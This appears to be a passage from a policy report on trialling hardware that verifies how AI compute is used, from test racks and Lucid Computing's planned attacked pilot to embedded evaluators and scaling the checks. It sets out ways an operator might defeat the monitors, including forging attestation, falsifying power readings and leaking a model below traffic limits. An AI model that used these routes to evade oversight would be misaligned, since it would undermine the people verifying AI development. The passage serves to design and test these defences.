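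With a separate rack, the host disconnects some servers from the main network and gives them their own switch. Nobody else's data passes through them, so researchers can open the servers, swap memory chips and pull out cables. A government-funded institute in Europe has agreed to something similar on two working servers.

The host may not be able to isolate exactly 16 accelerators, because servers share power, cooling and switches. In 2024 the first phase of Isambard-AI had 168 of its accelerators in a modular data centre that it shared with another supercomputer. If the host had to set aside a block that large for a month, it would lose about 121,000 accelerator-hours, or 3% of the full machine's output that month. Isolating the hardware also removes the ordinary users whose unpredictable jobs make a public cluster useful for testing. The host could bring some of them back by offering extra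 computing time to projects that agree to run on the test rack.

**Machines out of service.** Old equipment gives researchers the most freedom for the money. When UKRI added Zenith to its Gateway guidance, it removed Dawn, an older Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel accelerators. If Cambridge retires Dawn, a red team could open its servers or attach seals to them without taking computing time from anyone. Dawn's size would also make false alarms easier to measure. A monitor with a 3% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 30 of 1,024 accelerators that were idle or running declared work, but usually none or one of 16.

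Some older machines are available while still in service. The University of Manchester's *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) describes Bede, a cluster shared by universities in northern England. Demand for its newer Grace Hopper servers exceeds their capacity, but its older servers, which have Nvidia V100 accelerators, are not fully used. Bede no longer reserves time for outside researchers, so they would need a partner at one of the six universities that now support it.

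The V100 dates from 2017 and lacks the confidential-computing features of the H100, so it couldn't be used to test Nvidia's enclaves. The older Bede servers also use a different type of main processor from most current AI servers. These differences hardly matter for seals, cameras or a basic network tap, but they matter more for power readings, because a classifier that works on one chip may fail on another.

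Before opening a new cluster to users, engineers spend some time testing it, and a researcher could attach instruments then without interrupting anyone's work. Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* announced four new university systems for 2026 and 2027, so such opportunities arise. But the testing period may be short, the suppliers would want to finish on schedule, and faults in the new cluster could be mistaken for faults in the instrument. The period therefore suits a two-day installation better than a three-month red-team exercise.

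A dedicated cluster could have accelerators from several manufacturers, spare cable routes for taps, and servers that researchers may damage. The host could keep it running for years, so that later teams could repeat an attack or test an improved seal under the same conditions. Amodo's platform of instrumented accelerators already does part of this job, but it belongs to a company that builds verification equipment.

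A cluster's cost depends heavily on its size. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) announced £36 million for the expansion that led to Zenith. If that money bought 576 accelerators with their servers and network, each cost about £62,500, and 16 would cost about £1 million. This estimate is rough because the grant may have covered other things and a small buyer would pay more for each accelerator. The four new university systems will cost £76 million, an average of £19 million each, including five years of expert support.

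A research funder could afford a £1 million cluster, but its test conditions would be no more realistic than those of a test rack at an existing centre. Its advantage is that researchers would not have to return the machines. For a single trial, the funder would do better to pay an existing centre for a rack and some staff time. A dedicated cluster makes sense once several teams need to break equipment regularly. It would be most useful near a large public machine, where instruments that pass red-team testing could then be tested under ordinary use.

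## Trials inside operating data centres

Outsiders have hardly begun to test verification instruments in working data centres. Lucid Computing, which sells verification technology and so has an interest in the results, has announced two arrangements for such tests, one in California and one in Europe. AI companies have started to admit evaluators who use internal systems and talk to staff but don't open servers.

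### A cabinet in California

Lucid Computing offers researchers free use of a cabinet in Sunnyvale. They must publish, but a blog post is enough. Lucid decides the length of each stay case by case, and it welcomes graduate students as well as policy researchers who want to see how a data centre works. A fibre link connects the cabinet to Lucid's research equipment.

Because the site has no guaranteed accelerators and no fast training network, it is better suited to studying inspections than AI workloads. Our researcher could fit a tap and some seals, ask a colleague to swap a cable during a maintenance window, and see whether an inspector notices. She could also time how long the inspector takes to trace every cable, which would help in planning inspections of larger sites. Lucid lists no finished projects from the programme so far.

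### The European testbed

In Europe, Lucid plans a more ambitious trial, fitting its devices to two eight-accelerator servers at a government-funded institute. It aims to produce what it calls an attacked pilot, a complete system on working hardware that an independent team has tried to defeat and whose results are public. The project starts with three claims.

| Claim | Main evidence | Likely attack | Published target |
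|---|---|---|---|
| Where the machines are | An identity built into each server, used in location audits | Move a server or copy its identity | Detect an unauthorised move |
| What they were used for | Signed job list compared with power and network readings | Falsify power readings or send data by a hidden route | At most 10% error in computing estimated from power; detect traffic above an agreed limit |
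| Which model was loaded | Attestation by the processor and accelerators | Forge the attestation | None specific to this claim |

Most of the evidence comes from added devices. A board with a reconfigurable chip checks a server's firmware at startup, anchors the server's identity and signs the power readings. A programmable network card and a device that limits data flow monitor the data entering and leaving. The design also sends users' requests to randomly chosen machines, presumably so that the operator can't direct particular requests to a machine it has prepared.

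Another machine inside the cluster compares all these readings with the operator's signed list of jobs and issues a receipt. Each receipt is cryptographically chained to earlier ones, so nobody can remove one without being detected.

Lucid's devices commit to measurements of the network traffic and never keep a full copy of it. This protects customers' data, but the devices, unlike the one in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO*, leave an auditor no fingerprint of the data itself to check later. An operator might therefore send out a secretly trained model slowly, mixed in with ordinary answers and below the agreed limit. Lucid also plans to develop a system for rerunning declared work, which could close part of this gap, and to let attackers test it on its partners' clusters.

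The evidence for the third claim is the most doubtful, because it is the kind of attestation that researchers forged in 2025. Lucid includes forged attestation in its list of attacks, and MATS's *Lucid Computing*, which describes research projects that the firm would supervise, includes studying what an attacker with physical access to a machine can achieve. Lucid also combines several kinds of evidence so that one forged report is not enough. But the other evidence may not help much with the third claim, because two versions of a model that differ only in their weights would probably draw almost the same power.

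### Who builds and who attacks

Lucid builds the system and repairs any faults, while the institute's red team attacks it without showing Lucid the test plan. The planned attacks include breaking in through the debugging ports on circuit boards, flooding the system with traffic and tampering with the equipment by hand. Separating these roles prevents a conflict of interest, since a company that chose the attacks on its own product could leave out the ones it expected to succeed.

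The institute might not want to publish that attackers got through its network, though. Before testing begins, the two sides will therefore agree on rules that require them to publish the results, including failures. This is probably the best feature of the plan, although Lucid has not said who may redact a report or how long manufacturers will have to fix a flaw.

The acceptance targets are less convincing. Lucid does not say whether the 10% limit on error applies to the average job or the worst one. If the estimate for all 16 accelerators were 10% too low for a month, the operator could hide 1,152 accelerator-hours of work. Lucid also promises to fix every vulnerability the red team finds that is rated high or critical on the standard severity scale. This is a good policy but a poor measure of success, because a weak red team would find fewer flaws and make the target easier to meet.

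Lucid has not named the institute, so outsiders can't judge how independent it is or how realistic its workloads are. Lucid also hasn't reported any results. The project is due to last 18 months, so a full account is unlikely before the second half of 2027.

### How ready the components are

Lucid justifies its emphasis on attacks by citing Amodo's *Verification SitRep*, which grades the components of a verification system that reruns declared work. According to Lucid's summary, the algorithms have progressed significantly, but almost nothing else needed for a deployed system has. Amodo reportedly graded four areas as not on track: the security of the servers that do the reruns, the reporting of results, assurance that taps are properly installed, and physical security and audits. Red-teaming of the reruns had not started.

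Lucid is summarising another company's work here, and its own testbed is meant to fill these gaps. Amodo Design's published work on memory wipes, a separate component, makes Lucid's summary plausible in outline but doesn't confirm the individual grades. Amodo had a working algorithm and acceptable estimates for the time needed to wipe everything except the disks. But it had not yet calculated how long the verifier's random questions would take, worked out how to install its stripped-down operating system on real servers, or found a way to wipe network switches.

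### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different kind of access, in which outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed a few days later.

The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacted only confidential information and did not seek to approve whole reports.

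On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had admitted six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six have office space, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

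This is unusually close access, and for many questions it is more useful than an instrument. For example, an engineer can explain why a company skipped a safety test, which inspectors can't learn from a power probe.

The published terms do not cover the accelerators, however. The "company hardware" that METR's staff receive is presumably the ordinary equipment employees use, and the terms include no right to enter a data centre, attach an instrument or inspect firmware. They also exclude model architecture, customer data and legally privileged information. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the access extends to training, but that Anthropic counts some details of training and computing power as trade secrets. METR might therefore learn how much computing power a model used but be unable to publish the figure.

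METR's staff can compare Anthropic's job records with what its engineers say, but both come from Anthropic. If managers had falsified the records and few employees knew, the evaluators might not find out. An independent meter on the power supply could show that the records were wrong, and the evaluators could then ask who ran the extra job and why. It would make sense to have both the meter and the evaluators. A company that rents its accelerators might need its cloud provider's permission before anyone could install the meter.

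Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks, though it admits that the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners have legal powers, while METR works under an agreement with the company it examines.

METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware France's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Another planned evaluator, Faculty, is less clearly independent. It belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, and Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. The other evaluators have less access than METR, and those with the least access need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI had not yet presented its own plan when Tom's Hardware France covered the METR agreement in October.

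### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page voluntary accord on AI safety. Each company promises to control how its models behave, appoint an internal team to check the controls, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the auditor's task as assessing whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The four commitments do not mention data centres or chips, and the controls they describe mainly concern dangerous abilities and models that hack other systems, though an auditor could perhaps interpret the task to include locks, seals and firmware. Nvidia, which makes the accelerators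 in most of these trials, signed the accord but made no commitments about its hardware.

The accord also sets no common standard for audits. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it names neither a shared auditor nor a single testing method, and that the companies will develop standards among themselves. On 6 November, Desai (2026) was still asking in *Schellman CEO* who audits the auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services and would benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair because the accord does not define what an auditor must be qualified to examine.

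The government may provide more detail. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a federal task force announced on 4 October will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

### How to run a sound trial

To test an instrument on two borrowed servers, our researcher needs a claim precise enough for someone to prove it false. Lucid gives the example "this cluster ran only inference during the reporting period". Before testing this claim, she would list the accelerators by serial number, fix the dates and decide whether training a small LoRA add-on counts as a violation. She would also set a minimum size for a violation, such as ten minutes of training on one accelerator. Otherwise the instrument's builder could dismiss any violation it missed as too small to matter.

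The tester then decides what the cheat can do. A cheat who controls only the software can falsify readings from the accelerators' own counters but not from an external power probe. One who can spend 15 minutes alone with a server can try the physical attacks of 2025. The tester records the cheat's budget, time, knowledge of the design and access to the room, because a report that a system "resisted attack" means little without these details. The instrument's builder might also be dishonest, and the host will want to know that the instrument isn't being used to spy on it.

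Both sides inspect the instruments before anyone installs them. For example, the builder might deliver ten, and the host would pick two at random to install and two more to take apart. Because the builder doesn't know which ones the host will choose, it can't supply good devices for inspection and altered ones for installation. The inspectors record the firmware hashes, seal the cases and trace the cables to check that each tap is on the right one.

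For the next week or two, the servers run only permitted work to establish a baseline. The baseline should include harmless events that might look suspicious, such as restarts, software updates and a replaced part. Somebody has to supervise it, as Kimpson recommended, so that nobody secretly runs training during this period. The researcher then sets the alarm threshold and does not change it afterwards.

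Next, someone who did not build the instrument chooses the time, size and disguise of each violation by lottery, and leaves some days free of violations. The organiser gives both sides a hash of the schedule in advance and reveals the schedule at the end, so nobody can add an easy violation afterwards or delete one that the instrument missed.

A lottery tests only the disguises its organiser has thought of, so an independent red team also needs time to look for others. The team should receive the design documents, because a real cheat might steal them. If the team finds a reliable way to fool the instrument, a good score against the scheduled violations is no longer reassuring, since a cheat could use the same trick every time. After the builder fixes the flaw, the organiser has to draw up new violations, because the builder has seen the old ones.

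Even a perfect score leaves a surprising amount of doubt. Suppose the instrument catches all 30 violations. If its true miss rate is *m* and the violations are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *m*)^30. The highest miss rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that would give a perfect score only 5% of the time:

(1 − *m*)^30 = 0.05

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = about 9.5%

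The instrument could therefore still miss almost one violation in ten. If it had missed one of the 30, the limit would rise to about 15%. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the instrument would have to catch 299 violations in a row, which would take ten months at one a day.

The violations also have to be independent of one another. Thirty copies of the same training program, run on one server in one afternoon, might all succeed or fail for the same reason, and would then provide little more evidence than a single run. The researcher also has to report false alarms, because an instrument that constantly raises an alarm would miss no violations but would be useless for detecting them. Lucid has not published how many violations its testers will attempt, or what rates of misses and false alarms it would accept.

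Finally, our researcher publishes everything another team would need to judge the result, including the original plan, any changes to it, every miss and false alarm, and the hours the red team spent. She withholds only the details of flaws that the owners of affected equipment have not had time to fix.

### From 16 accelerators to 100,000

A small trial is good at finding flaws, because an attack that works on two servers will usually work on thousands. But checks that succeed in a small trial may not work on a large cluster. With eight accelerators in each server, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 servers.

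According to Lucid, the hardest parts of this step are the number of devices and making sure that each one is installed properly. If each of 12,500 servers needs one control board and one special network card, engineers have to install 25,000 devices. At two hours per server, ten teams working eight hours a day would take more than 300 working days.

In the small trial, inspectors can open both servers, but at the large site they have to sample. If the operator tampered with the devices in 25 servers, which is enough to hide the work of 200 accelerators, inspectors would have to open about 1,400 servers chosen at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. Under the scheme in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the taps' security also depends on physical monitoring, which is easy when the equipment fits in one rack but much harder across several halls with hundreds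 of people coming and going.

*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes extending chips' existing security features across a whole data centre. This would reduce the number of added devices, but the verifier would depend more heavily on the kind of attestation that failed in 2025.

False alarms multiply as well. Suppose the two servers run permitted work for 30 days without a single false alarm. That is 60 server-days, and by the same reasoning as before, the true rate could still be about 3 ÷ 60 = 0.05 false alarms per server per day. At the large site this would mean:

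12,500 × 0.05 = 625 false alarms a day

The real number might be far lower, but a month on two servers can't show that it is.

In the large cluster, what Lucid's 10% target means also depends on whether the servers share the same error. If every server's power estimate is 10% too low, perhaps because the software misjudges a new type of job, the operator could hide the work of 10,000 accelerators. If each server's error is instead random and independent, most of the errors cancel out, and the typical error in the total falls to 10% ÷ √12,500, or about 0.09%, equivalent to 90 accelerators. Two servers are too few to show which case is closer to the truth.

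A large cluster also has several layers of switches, whereas two servers can share one switch, and data may take a new route when a switch fails. Cankaya notes that engineers can add taps at different levels of the network. Fewer taps are needed at the edge, but each has to handle more data. Thousands of accelerators often have to wait for the slowest one, so a delay that nobody would notice on two servers might hold up all the work in a large cluster.

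Memory wipes have a similar problem. Amodo Design points out that all the machines have to be wiped at the same time, or the operator could move data from a machine awaiting its turn to one already wiped. This interrupts a few jobs on two servers, but it stops all the work in a large cluster whose machines can all exchange data.

If technicians open each server for repairs once a year on average, the small trial might see no repairs in a month, while the large site would see about 34 a day. After each repair, somebody has to reseal the server and confirm that the technician changed only the faulty part. If the instruments last ten years on average, about seven of the 25,000 will also fail every day. The verifier could insist that a server stop work whenever its instrument fails, but this would be expensive for an honest operator, while letting the server continue would give a dishonest operator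 a reason to make instruments fail.

Intermediate trials could reduce some of this uncertainty long before anyone equips 100,000 accelerators. A month-long trial on 1,000 accelerators (125 servers) would give 3,750 server-days of permitted work. If it produced no false alarms, the upper limit on false alarms for the 100,000-accelerator cluster would fall from 625 a day to about 10.
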